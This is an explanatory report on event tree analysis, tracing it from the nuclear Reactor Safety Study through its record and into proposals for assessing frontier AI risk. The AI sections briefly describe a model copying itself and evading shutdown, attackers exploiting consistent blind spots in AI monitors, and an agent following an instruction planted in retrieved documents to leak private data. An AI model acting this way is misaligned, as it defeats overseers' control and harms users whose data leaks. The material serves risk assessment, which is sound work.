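# Event tree analysis and its use in assessing frontier AI risk

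## How does an event tree work?

Event tree analysis is a method of risk assessment that starts from one unwanted event and follows what could happen next. Engineers call the starting point, such as a coolant pipe breaking or a fire starting, the initiating event. Barriers are the systems, procedures and human actions meant to stop that event from causing harm or to limit the harm. The diagram forks at each barrier, with one branch for success and one for failure. A complete path through the forks is called a sequence, and its outcome is called an end state. Once analysts have put a probability on every branch, they can calculate how often to expect each end state.

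The method came into common use through the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in October 1975. It is part of a larger practice called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reduces PRA to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? More recently, researchers have turned to event trees for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), for example, review event trees alongside other classical techniques and show how risk modellers could adapt them to advanced AI. This section starts with the nuclear version because its designers explained their reasoning at almost every fork.

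### Why reactor engineers needed it

The idea behind event trees is older than the diagram. In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, where the company ran plutonium reactors for the US government, proposed treating a disaster as a "chain of events" and combining estimates of the chance of each small malfunction. As Bartel recounts, the company's staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers knew enough about the other group's field. In 1964 General Electric staff admitted that their attempts at a failure model had not succeeded.

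The WASH-1400 team, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor), faced much the same difficulty but had better tools. Appendix I of the study, NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), describes the problem. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past claims, but reactors had too short an operating history for anyone to estimate the risk of rare accidents that way. The analysts had to build their estimate from parts for which they had some evidence.

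They describe the event tree as a modified form of the decision tree, which they borrowed from business. Decision analysts use decision trees to lay out choices whose results depend on later chance events. Reactor safety systems mostly start automatically, so few decisions arise along the way, and they thought "event tree" was a better name. The change is easy to reverse, since analysts can extend a risk analysis to a decision analysis by adding decision points to the model, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

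WASH-1400 may not have been the first study to use event trees. An unnamed engineer who had worked on a British reactor design claims to have drawn the same kind of diagram in August 1968 and to have added up the frequencies of all the sequences that damaged the core. The claim is one person's detailed recollection, left in a comment under *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a blog post by the NRC's historian.

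### Building the pipe-break tree

The example in Appendix I begins with a break in the piping that carries cooling water through a reactor. Stopping the nuclear reaction does not make the plant safe, since the fuel goes on giving off heat from radioactive decay, and without water it melts. The analysts began with functions, the things that have to happen after a break whatever the design of the plant, and left the particular pumps and valves for later. They listed five, in roughly the order in which a plant would need them:

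1. Reactor shutdown stops the fission reaction.
2. Emergency core cooling keeps the fuel from melting.
3. Radioactivity removal cleans the air inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor.
4. Heat removal keeps pressure from building up in the containment.
5. Containment integrity keeps the remaining radioactive material away from the environment.

Each of the five functions either works or fails, so the full tree has 2⁵ = 32 sequences. In the first, every function works and the consequences are quite small. A function whose failure can disable others belongs early in the tree, because its outcome determines which later functions can still work.

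Much of the skill lies in reducing the size of the tree. The analysts first left out reactor shutdown, partly to simplify the illustration and partly because some breaks do not require it. In a pressurised-water reactor, one of the two designs they studied, a large break empties the cooling system so fast that fission adds little further heat. The emergency water also contains boron, which keeps the reaction from restarting. Leaving out shutdown reduced the tree to four functions and 16 sequences.

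They then split emergency cooling into two phases, injection and recirculation, because the core's cooling needs change. During injection, which lasts the first few minutes, the plant must force a lot of water into the core at fairly high pressure. After that, it needs a gentler flow for a long time, so it recirculates spilled water by pumping it from the bottom of the containment back through the core. The split brought the tree back to five forks and 32 sequences.

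Twenty of those drop out once someone thinks about the physics. If injection fails, the core melts, and recirculation can no longer prevent it. Removing the recirculation fork from that half of the tree leaves 24 sequences. A melted core will also breach the containment, so on those paths the containment fork goes too. In the other half of the tree, where injection has worked, a failure of heat removal eventually bursts the containment and makes the water so hot that the recirculation pumps stop working, so neither of those functions needs a fork of its own. And if recirculation fails by itself, the core melts late and the containment fails after it. Six patterns survive:

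| Injection | Heat removal | Recirculation | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | works | holds |
| works | works | works | fails |
| works | works | fails | fails as a result |
| works | fails | fails as a result | fails as a result |
| fails | works | no longer matters | fails as a result |
| fails | fails | no longer matters | fails as a result |

Radioactivity removal can work or fail in each of the six, which makes twelve sequences. The core melts and the containment fails in both of the last two rows, but the analysts kept them separate because heat removal affects how and when the containment fails, and so how much radioactive material escapes.

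The thirteenth sequence is loss of electric power. Injection, recirculation, heat removal and radioactivity removal all need electricity, so one power failure would disable all of them. This is a common-cause failure (called "common mode failure" in WASH-1400), in which several barriers fail for one shared reason. Because this failure mattered so much, the analysts gave power its own fork at the front of the tree, with a single failure branch running straight to the end.

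Each fork also needs a definition of failure, which takes judgement. A fork has no branch for partial success unless someone adds one. One spray system in the pressurised-water reactor had four independent sets of equipment, and regulators counted two as enough. One set alone would still have removed a significant amount of heat, but the analysts scored that as failure. In boiling-water reactors, the other design in the study, if shutdown fails after a pipe break, the emergency water restarts the fission reaction. The reaction then blows the water out of the core and stops, until the water runs back and the cycle repeats. Nobody knew how long a core could withstand this, so the analysts assumed it would melt. They generally chose the more pessimistic interpretation when they were unsure.

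The thirteen-sequence tree was for teaching. The working trees replaced functions with actual plant systems and passed the sequences that melted the core on to a second tree, which covered the ways a containment can fail. For a large break in the pressurised-water reactor the two trees together could in principle have produced about 4,000 sequences, and the analysts got this down to about 150. They calculated that the pruning cut the number of possible interactions to check for common-cause failures from about 48,000 to 1,500, a factor of 32, and by a factor of 320 for the boiling-water reactor. (They went on to describe this as about three orders of magnitude, which is generous.)

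An event tree covers only accidents that begin with its one initiating event, so analysts need a separate way to list the initiating events. The WASH-1400 team used physics. Most of the radioactive material in a plant, by far, is in the core. A large release requires the fuel to melt, and fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the plant carries away. That imbalance can come from a loss of coolant, or from a disturbance that raises the power or weakens the cooling. The analysts searched for initiating events in those two categories and concluded that they had very probably missed no dominant contributor to the risk, though they would not guarantee that the list was complete.

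### From branches to numbers

The arithmetic rests on one rule of probability, which Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls essential to all computations of this kind: the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Applied along a whole sequence, it gives

f(sequence) = f(initiating event) × P(B₁) × P(B₂ | B₁) × … × P(Bₙ | B₁, …, Bₙ₋₁)

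where f is a frequency, B₁ is what happens at the first barrier (success or failure), B₂ what happens at the second, and the vertical bar means "given". Each P is a branch probability. It is conditional: it describes how likely a barrier is to work or fail after everything that has already happened on that path.

An initiating event has a frequency, such as once in a thousand years, while each branch has a probability, which is a number between 0 and 1 with no units. The British engineer who commented on the historian's post complains that even senior PRA practitioners talk as though frequency and probability were interchangeable.

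The probability that a barrier fails can differ between paths in the same tree. In the pressurised-water reactor, a single control system starts both radioactivity removal and heat removal. If radioactivity removal has worked, the control system must have sent its signal, so heat removal can fail only from other causes, such as a broken pump. If radioactivity removal has failed, the control system may be the cause, so heat removal is more likely to fail as well. The NRC analysts therefore gave the two branches different symbols. Similarly, in the containment tree, a rupture from excess pressure is likely if heat removal has failed, but the chance is negligible if it has worked, so the analysts deleted that branch.

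To get from sequences to risk, an analyst attaches a consequence C to each end state, such as a number of deaths or an amount of radioactive material, and adds up:

R = Σ f(sequence) × C(sequence)

The sum covers all the sequences, and all the trees if there are several initiating events. It gives the average loss per year. Paté-Cornell calls such an average a simple but insufficient definition of risk, because many decision-makers care more about the extremes. One death every year and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths have the same average. The WASH-1400 team kept more of the information by grouping sequences with similar consequences and adding up the probabilities in each group, which shows how likely each level of harm is.

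### Where the branch probabilities come from

Many barriers have no failure record. WASH-1400 calculated most of its failure probabilities from fault trees because there were few data on how often functions such as emergency cooling fail. A fault tree runs in the opposite direction from an event tree, starting with one failure, the top event, and working back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The nuclear industry adopted the technique from aerospace, where engineers had used it on the Minuteman missile.

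Two kinds of junction do most of the work. At an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. A pump delivers no water if its motor breaks, or its power fails, or its inlet valve stays shut. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together: two pumps, either of which could do the job alone, leave the core dry only if the first fails and the second fails. In symbols,

OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

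AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

When failures are rare, the last term of the OR formula is tiny, so adding the probabilities is close enough. But even for rare failures, the AND formula reduces to P(A) × P(B) only when the two failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the probability of the other.

The analyst draws the fault tree down to parts for which failure data exist, such as valves, motors and switches, then enters their failure probabilities and calculates upwards through the gates. The probability at the top becomes a branch probability in the event tree. Analysts still use the two kinds of tree together in this way. In a safety report for a UK reactor, EDF Energy used fault trees to estimate how likely each system was to fail, and event trees to estimate how often each initiating event would lead to core damage. The software it used tracked the dependencies within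 each sequence.

The tracking matters because fault trees for different systems often contain the same part. In the pressurised-water reactor of WASH-1400, one storage tank supplied the high-pressure injection system, the low-pressure injection system and the spray that cleans the air in the containment. The tank therefore appears in three fault trees. Take any two of the systems, and let t be the probability that the tank fails, and a and b the probabilities that the systems fail for reasons of their own. An analyst who solves each fault tree separately gets roughly t + a for one system and t + b for the other, and multiplying them gives (t + a) × (t + b). That is the right answer for a plant with two tanks. With one tank, the probability that both systems fail is

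t + (1 − t) × a × b

If the systems are well built, a × b is very small and the total probability is close to t. WASH-1400 therefore combined the fault trees of all the systems that fail in a given sequence before calculating the sequence's probability. In the combined tree, the tank's failure is a single event that can affect every system connected to it.

Some shared causes, such as human error, may not appear on a diagram of the hardware. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because somebody maintained both incorrectly. Errors in estimating the effect of shared causes can be large. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission hired a Californian firm, Research Planning Corporation, to estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. The firm's estimates ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million billion. At the lowest estimate, a reactor would run on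 average for some 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission did not use the figures, and attributed much of the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical plant, an initiating event happens once in 1,000 years, and two barriers stand between it and disaster. Each barrier fails 1 time in 100.

If the barriers are independent, the frequency of disaster is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million a year. If the second barrier instead fails half the time once the first has failed, the frequency is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/2, or 5 in a million a year, which is fifty times higher. The table shows how many times each sequence is expected to occur in a million years.

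| Sequence | Independent barriers | Linked barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Both barriers work | 980.1 | 985 |
| Only the first fails | 9.9 | 5 |
| Only the second fails | 9.9 | 5 |
| Both fail | 0.1 | 5 |

In both columns, each barrier fails in 10 of the 1,000 initiating events. Someone who tested the barriers one at a time would measure a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each and could not tell which column described the plant. An ordinary shared part, such as the water tank, would produce the second column if it caused about half of each barrier's failures.

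The event tree does not cause the error in the first column, though people sometimes blame it. The NRC analysts wrote in Appendix I: "The form of the tree does not imply independence among failure events." The formula gives the right answer if the analyst enters conditional probabilities. An analyst who writes the same 1 in 100 at every fork, usually because no other number is available, is assuming independence. The diagram does make this mistake easy. The NRC analysts called their trees "deceptively simple in appearance" and added written descriptions of each sequence because many of the relationships would not fit into a drawing.

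### Joining the two trees: the bow tie

An event tree can be joined to a fault tree that ends at the failure where the event tree begins. Engineers call the combined diagram a bow tie. It shows causes on the left, consequences on the right, and the shared failure, again called the top event, at the knot. If the top event is the pipe break, the left side might show corrosion, a bad weld and excess pressure, each with barriers that should prevent the break, such as inspections or relief valves. The right side would show emergency cooling, heat removal and the containment, which limit the consequences.

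A bow tie is easier to read than a stack of fault trees and event trees, and people often draw one without numbers to see which barriers guard against which causes. It contains less information than the WASH-1400 analysis, in which fault trees supplied the failure probability of each barrier at the forks of the event tree. The two-sided layout can also mislead. An earthquake belongs on the left as a cause of the broken pipe, but as the NRC analysts pointed out, it could also disable the safety systems that respond to the break. An analyst who draws it only on the left will give the barriers on the right the failure probabilities they would have without an earthquake.

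## How reliable have event trees been in nuclear safety?

### The results of WASH-1400

From the late 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a major reactor accident at about one in a million per year of operation. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces the figure to a poll of experts. Rasmussen expected to confirm it, and in May 1973, before his team had done much fault-tree work, he gave the commission a similar rough estimate. The team's August 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

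The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gave a final figure of about 1 in 20,000 (5 × 10⁻⁵) for the probability of core melt. The team thought its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five, and gave 3 in 10,000 as an upper bound for core melt. Much of the risk came from small pipe breaks and from disturbances such as a loss of outside power. Large pipe breaks, long the main focus of reactor design, contributed only about a tenth as much as the leading causes.

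The executive summary compared these risks with more familiar ones. Someone living near one of the 100 plants expected by 1980 had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, against 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. A reactor accident would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteor would.

Those comparisons counted only deaths within about a year of the accident, so the study's best-known graphs left out most of the people a severe accident would kill. The worst accident in the study would cause 3,300 such deaths. It would also cause some 45,000 deaths from cancer, at about 1,500 a year, mostly between 10 and 40 years afterwards. The team explained in a footnote that it had no matching data on long-term deaths from other kinds of accident.

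### The criticism

About 90 organisations and individuals commented on the draft of WASH-1400. After the draft was released, in March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables that served safety systems. The NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) acknowledges that the draft had contained no numerical estimate for such a fire. The team added one only after the fire. It concluded that fires might contribute about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a modest addition equal to a fifth of the total from all other causes.

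Erdmann, Fullwood and colleagues reviewed the draft in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (1977) for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power companies fund. They approved of the method but noted that the study team had no systematic procedure for finding common-cause failures. They also objected that the trees treated a core as either intact or completely melted, although the releases in those two cases differed by five orders of magnitude in the boiling-water reactor. Allowing for partial melting might have lowered the estimated risk.

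The earthquake calculation depended heavily on one guess about shared causes. The team estimated that an earthquake of the size a plant was designed for would disable any one safety system 1 time in 1,000. A melt would generally require two systems to fail. The chance of both failing was 1 in a million if the failures were independent and 1 in 1,000 if they were completely linked. Having no better information, the team took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3 in 100,000, and allowed a factor of 30 either way. It concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk.

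The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a US advocacy group, criticises nuclear risk assessments more broadly. It says analysts assume that plants obey the safety rules, even though more than a thousand violations are found each year. It says they also assume that ageing does no damage and that reactor pressure vessels cannot fail. The last criticism does not quite fit WASH-1400, which put the chance of a vessel rupture at 1 in 10 million per year, but a probability that small adds little to the total risk estimate.

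### The Lewis report

In July 1977, the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis because members of Congress had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. The seven reviewers included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the combination of event trees and fault trees sound, and the best tool available where there were enough data. They could not tell whether the study's core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that its error range was too narrow, but could not say by how much.

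Lewis and colleagues found mistakes in both directions. The study's treatment of common-cause failures probably made reactors look too safe. In the other direction, its team had given little credit to people's ability to improvise during an accident, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done. The data were thin and some of the statistical methods were wrong. Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people were negligible. They noted that no event tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, so any result is open to revision.

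In *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television programme, Lewis agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were. EPRI's reviewers had raised most of the same issues but were more confident about the number. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the results of WASH-1400 were probably too pessimistic, and if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

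The NRC agreed with Lewis. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) that withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and called the overall risk estimate unreliable. The commission still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the techniques to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, as long as poor data did not spoil the comparison. They were not to estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem without adequate data, or to base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's numbers.

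### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators mistakenly thought the system held too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted.

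WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not give enough priority to small breaks, disturbances and human error. The accident restored the method's reputation. Later inquiries called for more risk assessment, according to a short NRC history, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing probabilistic risk assessment as important to licensing, new designs and inspection priorities.

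The study predicted the type of accident better than how it unfolded. Its fault trees included human errors such as miscalibrating sensors, and assigned higher error rates to operators under stress. It is harder to model a crew that misunderstands an accident and turns down a safety system that is working. The event tree has a fork for emergency cooling, but the probabilities at that fork account for such a misunderstanding only if an analyst thinks of it beforehand.

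At Three Mile Island, the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, the containment held, and little radioactive material escaped. WASH-1400 had pruned that branch because it assumed that a melted core always breaches the containment. In this case, its pessimism about partial failures made a core melt look more dangerous than it turned out to be.

### Predicted and observed core melts

By the end of 2023, the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five cores had melted in three major accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. This count excludes partial melts in several early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966. At the WASH-1400 rate, the expected number of core melts is 1 (5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year × 20,000 reactor-years).

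| What to count | Number | Reactor-years (rounded) | Observed rate | Number expected from WASH-1400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
| Accidents, United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |

The observed rates are three to five times the estimate and just inside the study's upper bound of 3 in 10,000. With so few events, luck could explain much of the gap. If accidents are independent and the expected number is 1, the chance of three or more is about 8%. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are consistent with any true rate between about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 2,300 (a 95% confidence interval). That range includes the WASH-1400 figure and a figure eight times as high, but one in a million is far below it.

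Analysts have tried to learn more from the record by including near misses. A 1982 report by Science Applications, a contractor that had worked on WASH-1400, concluded that the earlier study's probabilities were too low. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the contractor's estimate was 30 times too high.

A single worldwide rate also combines very different plants. WASH-1400 examined two American water-cooled reactors, whereas the Chernobyl reactor used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and had no comparable containment. Estimates also varied widely among American plants. In April 1989 the NRC published a draft of NUREG-1150, an updated study of five of them, and this time it commissioned a peer review. In the final version of 1990, the average estimates of core damage from causes inside the plant ranged from about 4 in a million per reactor-year at the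 safest plants to about 3 in 10,000 at Zion in Illinois.

Plants also change over time, partly because owners fix the weaknesses that a risk assessment uncovers, and those fixes make its estimate out of date. The WASH-1400 team warned against multiplying its figure by the 1,000 reactors it imagined for the year 2000, because it expected newer plants to be safer. The worldwide comparison goes against that warning. It can rule out wildly optimistic figures, but it cannot show whether the estimate was right for the two plants in 1975.

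### Fukushima

One of the important sequences in WASH-1400 was a loss of electric power. For the pressurised-water reactor, the team multiplied three numbers:

0.2 × (1.5 × 10⁻⁴) × 0.2 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The first is how often a plant loses outside power, about once in five years. The second is the chance that the backup water supply to the steam generators then fails, and the third is the chance that outside power stays off for more than about an hour. The first and third came from experience with ordinary power cuts.

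On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to Fukushima Daiichi, on the coast of Japan. The emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the site. The operator had planned for one of about 6 metres. The water flooded nearly all the generators, along with switchgear and some of the batteries, and wrecked much of what the staff needed to restore power. Three reactor cores melted over the next few days.

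The sequence was familiar, but the tsunami changed every number in it. Geologists date the last comparable tsunami on that coast to the year 869, which suggests a rate of very roughly one in 1,000 years. If such a wave nearly always leads to a core melt, tsunamis alone would cause one about once in 1,000 years, 20 times the WASH-1400 rate for all causes. WASH-1400 had considered "tidal waves" at American plants and judged the risk negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. Erdmann and colleagues had warned in 1977 that an external event could strike several reactors on one site at once.

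PRA practitioners defend the method by pointing out that it can handle all of this. An analyst can make the tsunami the initiating event and ask how each barrier would perform in a flooded plant. That analysis would have shown that a single wave could reach both the generators and the switchgear. On this view, the fault lay with those who underestimated the wave and never did the analysis properly.

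The defence is right about the arithmetic, but even on this defence the result depends on the list of initiating events and on the estimate of how often each occurs. An event tree provides no check on either, and better data on pumps and valves would not have helped at Fukushima.

### Trees with millions of paths

A tree grows very quickly as analysts add events and dependencies. In *Comparison of Event Tree, Fault Tree and Markov Methods*, James, Harris and Hall studied the containment of Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor then under construction in England. The original containment tree had 30 questions, which with two answers each would give about a billion paths (2³⁰) before pruning. James and colleagues note that containment trees often have many millions of paths.

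They give two reasons. Analysts add forks where they do not understand the physics, and repeat forks where they do not know the order of events. To keep the tree manageable, they then group similar paths partway through, which discards detail they have just added. James and colleagues cut their own version to 15 questions by considering only hydrogen explosions.

Even the smaller tree produced a result that few people would have guessed from a list of safety equipment. In one type of accident, the containment was almost ten times as likely to fail if its sprays and cooling fans worked as if both had broken down, because sprays condense steam that would otherwise help to prevent hydrogen from exploding. The result covers only one way for a containment to fail, so it does not show that the sprays should be switched off. The tree's results were also more sensitive to the explosion probabilities,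 which rested on judgement alone, than to a steam limit for which there was some experimental evidence.

Pruning an event tree also carries risks. For the pressurised-water reactor, WASH-1400 reduced about 130,000 possible sequences to 78, of which 51 involved the failure of at most one safety system. The report took this as a sign that common-cause failures between systems could have little effect on the result. But analysts will prune a sequence with several failures because it looks improbable, unless they have already identified a common cause.

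### Finding weak points and predicting disaster

Event trees have worked best for finding weak points and ranking them. In the pressurised-water reactor that WASH-1400 studied, two valves in a row kept high-pressure coolant out of a system that could not withstand it. One valve could stick open without anyone knowing, and a rupture of the other would then start an accident. WASH-1400 estimated the chance of this at 4 in a million per year and found that the sequence dominated the risk of large releases. Testing the valves every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely. The case for testing would have been much the same if the true chance had been 1 or 20 in a million. Lewis and colleagues reported that the affected reactors had already dealt with the problem by 1978.

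A ranking of accident sequences can still be correct when errors affect all the sequences alike. It is less reliable when the data are good for one sequence and poor for another, and it can't account for a cause that the analysts didn't list.

Estimating the absolute probability of a disaster with the same tree is much harder, because every omission and misjudged dependency adds error to the total. In a dispute around 1970 over whether reactors might fail to shut down in an emergency, General Electric put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that experts in three countries put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

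Operating experience can show that an estimate as bad as General Electric's is wrong, but it cannot confirm a very low one. Even if no core had ever melted, 20,000 reactor-years would show only that the rate was probably below about 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year. Anyone who claims a much lower rate is relying on the model. Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, doubted in 1978 that analysts could ever justify high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience.

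## Who has proposed event trees for AI, and what are the objections?

### Barrett and Baum's trees for superintelligence

In *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (2017), Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum proposed using fault trees and event trees to study the risk that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than people across a broad range of subjects.

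Their fault tree contains most of the model. The top event is the catastrophe, which requires four conditions: superintelligence is physically possible, somebody builds one, it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and its actions are unsafe. People could build a superintelligence directly or build a "seed" AI that designs ever more intelligent successors. The superintelligence's actions are unsafe if its goals are unsafe and nothing deters it from pursuing them.

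The two event trees are much smaller. One has a single fork, where superintelligence is either possible (probability p) or impossible (probability 1 − p). The other has a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100, each with the probability that a decisive intellectual breakthrough comes in that year.

Neither tree traces barriers after an accident begins. Whether superintelligence is possible is a fact nobody yet knows, so that fork records an analyst's uncertainty rather than an event. The tree of years is a diagram of a probability distribution over dates. Barrett and Baum also reversed the arrangement in the nuclear study WASH-1400, where fault trees supplied probabilities for the forks of the event tree. In their model, the event trees supply inputs to the fault tree. The closest thing to a barrier is deterrence, which appears in the fault tree.

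Barrett and Baum put no numbers into their trees. They expected to find no data for much of a model like this, and suggested asking AI experts which steps matter and technology forecasters how long steps like these usually take. They also thought that people often learn more from the discussion needed to build a risk model than from the result.

### Why Koessler and Schuett left event trees out

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques that companies trying to build human-level AI could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They compiled more than 100 techniques from the international standard IEC 31010 and these four industries, then selected ten, which did not include event tree analysis.

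| Technique | What a company would do | Their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Develop possible futures and look for risks in each | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Work back from a risk to its causes, category by category | Recommended |
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort risks into categories and look for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draw how causes and consequences affect one another | Recommended |
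| Delphi technique | Collect anonymous expert forecasts over several rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how each event would change the chance of the others | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Map the controls before and after an unwanted event | Recommended |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Look for ways in which controls could fail to keep a system safe | Encouraged |
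| Checklists | Answer set questions before routine decisions | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and severity | Strongly recommended |

They excluded techniques that cover only business risks, neglect rare disasters, or test whether people perform routine tasks reliably, as well as many that engineers had developed to assess hardware. They preferred techniques that can handle complex interactions, combine different people's views and clarify future developments. They generally chose qualitative techniques over quantitative ones because the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is so hard to estimate, although they thought companies should at least try to estimate it.

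The paper's appendix lists event tree analysis as a traditional hardware technique that "may be too simplistic" for catastrophic AI risks and overlaps with techniques the paper had selected. According to the main text, event trees and fault trees reduce risks to binary events and linear causal chains, but an AI catastrophe would involve technical, economic, political and social factors that affect one another. This objection applies to the two kinds of tree "on their own", and the paper says variations of them might be very useful.

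Koessler and Schuett did keep event trees in two supporting roles. A company doing scenario analysis can draw one to combine the events that might shape its future, and the right side of a bow tie diagram is an event tree. One of their suggested bow ties covers a model that copies itself during or just after training. Possible causes of the copying include access to extra hardware, or a person the model has persuaded to help. On the consequence side, the off-switch might not stop the copies, and staff might not know whether they had found them all. Controls on that side include automatic detection of copies and a response plan.

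Part of Koessler and Schuett's case against event trees is weak. They valued bow ties for focusing on controls, but nuclear event trees also focus on controls, since most of their forks represent barriers. Forks don't have to be binary either. One fork in Barrett and Baum's tree of years has 86 branches. The objection about linear chains is harder to answer, and Koessler and Schuett acknowledged that it applies to bow ties too.

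### When one AI keeps another in check

Koessler and Schuett said that companies should reconsider the excluded hardware techniques if hardware became more critical, for example if one AI system were used to keep another, dangerous one in check. A monitoring program resembles a safety component because people depend on it to work when something else goes wrong, although it is not hardware in the usual sense.

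That condition now holds, at least in part. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) mentions runtime monitoring and input and output filters among current safeguards, and some of those filters are language models. It is less clear whether the systems they check are dangerous enough to count.

Event trees are now worth reconsidering because they suit AI monitors quite well. A monitor either flags an action or misses it, and a developer can estimate the miss rate by testing the monitor on known examples. But analysts can't treat these misses as random breakdowns, as they might with a valve. A monitor that misses 1 attack in 100 may miss that same attack every time, so an attacker who finds it can use it again. Two monitors built on the same model may also miss the same attacks, which would be a common-cause failure.

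### Later proposals

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the whole practice of PRA to AI, and focused much of their work on finding hazards. Their taxonomy has four main categories: an AI system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society or nature it could harm. Assessors imagine each entry in turn at its highest plausible level, holding the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then look at pairs of entries, because advanced reasoning and detailed knowledge of computer security, for example, may be more dangerous together than either is alone.

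The assessors trace a path from each hazard to harm. They can work forwards with event trees, or backwards from the harm with fault trees. In one example, an attacker plants a document in the collection an AI agent consults. The agent later retrieves the document, follows an instruction hidden in it and sends private data to someone who should not have it.

Instead of exact probabilities, assessors choose from broad bands of severity and likelihood. As Touzet and colleagues report, the severity bands run from marginal to globally catastrophic, and assessors estimate likelihood with this formula:

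P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

This is the product rule for one path through an event tree, without the frequency of an initiating event. Bands suit the quality of the evidence better than decimals would, but they make small changes harder to detect, such as when a safeguard halves a risk yet leaves it in the same band. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, and say they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

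Touzet and colleagues give a sample event tree for AI that looks more like the nuclear kind. The initiating event is the release, without enough safeguards, of a model that can create a highly convincing phishing scheme (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or other access). Three questions follow:

1. Does anyone adapt the model for malicious cyber attacks?
2. If so, do existing defences detect the new method?
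3. If not, do the attackers compromise critical national infrastructure?

The tree has four sequences, and its end states range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid. Only the question about defences concerns a barrier, while the others are about what attackers do and how far they get.

The example also shows how much the result depends on the choice of initiating event. A pipe break tests the emergency cooling once, but a released model could be used in thousands of attacks. If defences stop 99.9% of attacks and attackers make 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Entering 0.999 at the defence fork is therefore a mistake when the tree starts with the model's release, because 0.999 is the chance of stopping a single attack. An analyst can avoid this mistake by starting the tree with one attack and estimating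 the number of attacks separately.

### What European rules require

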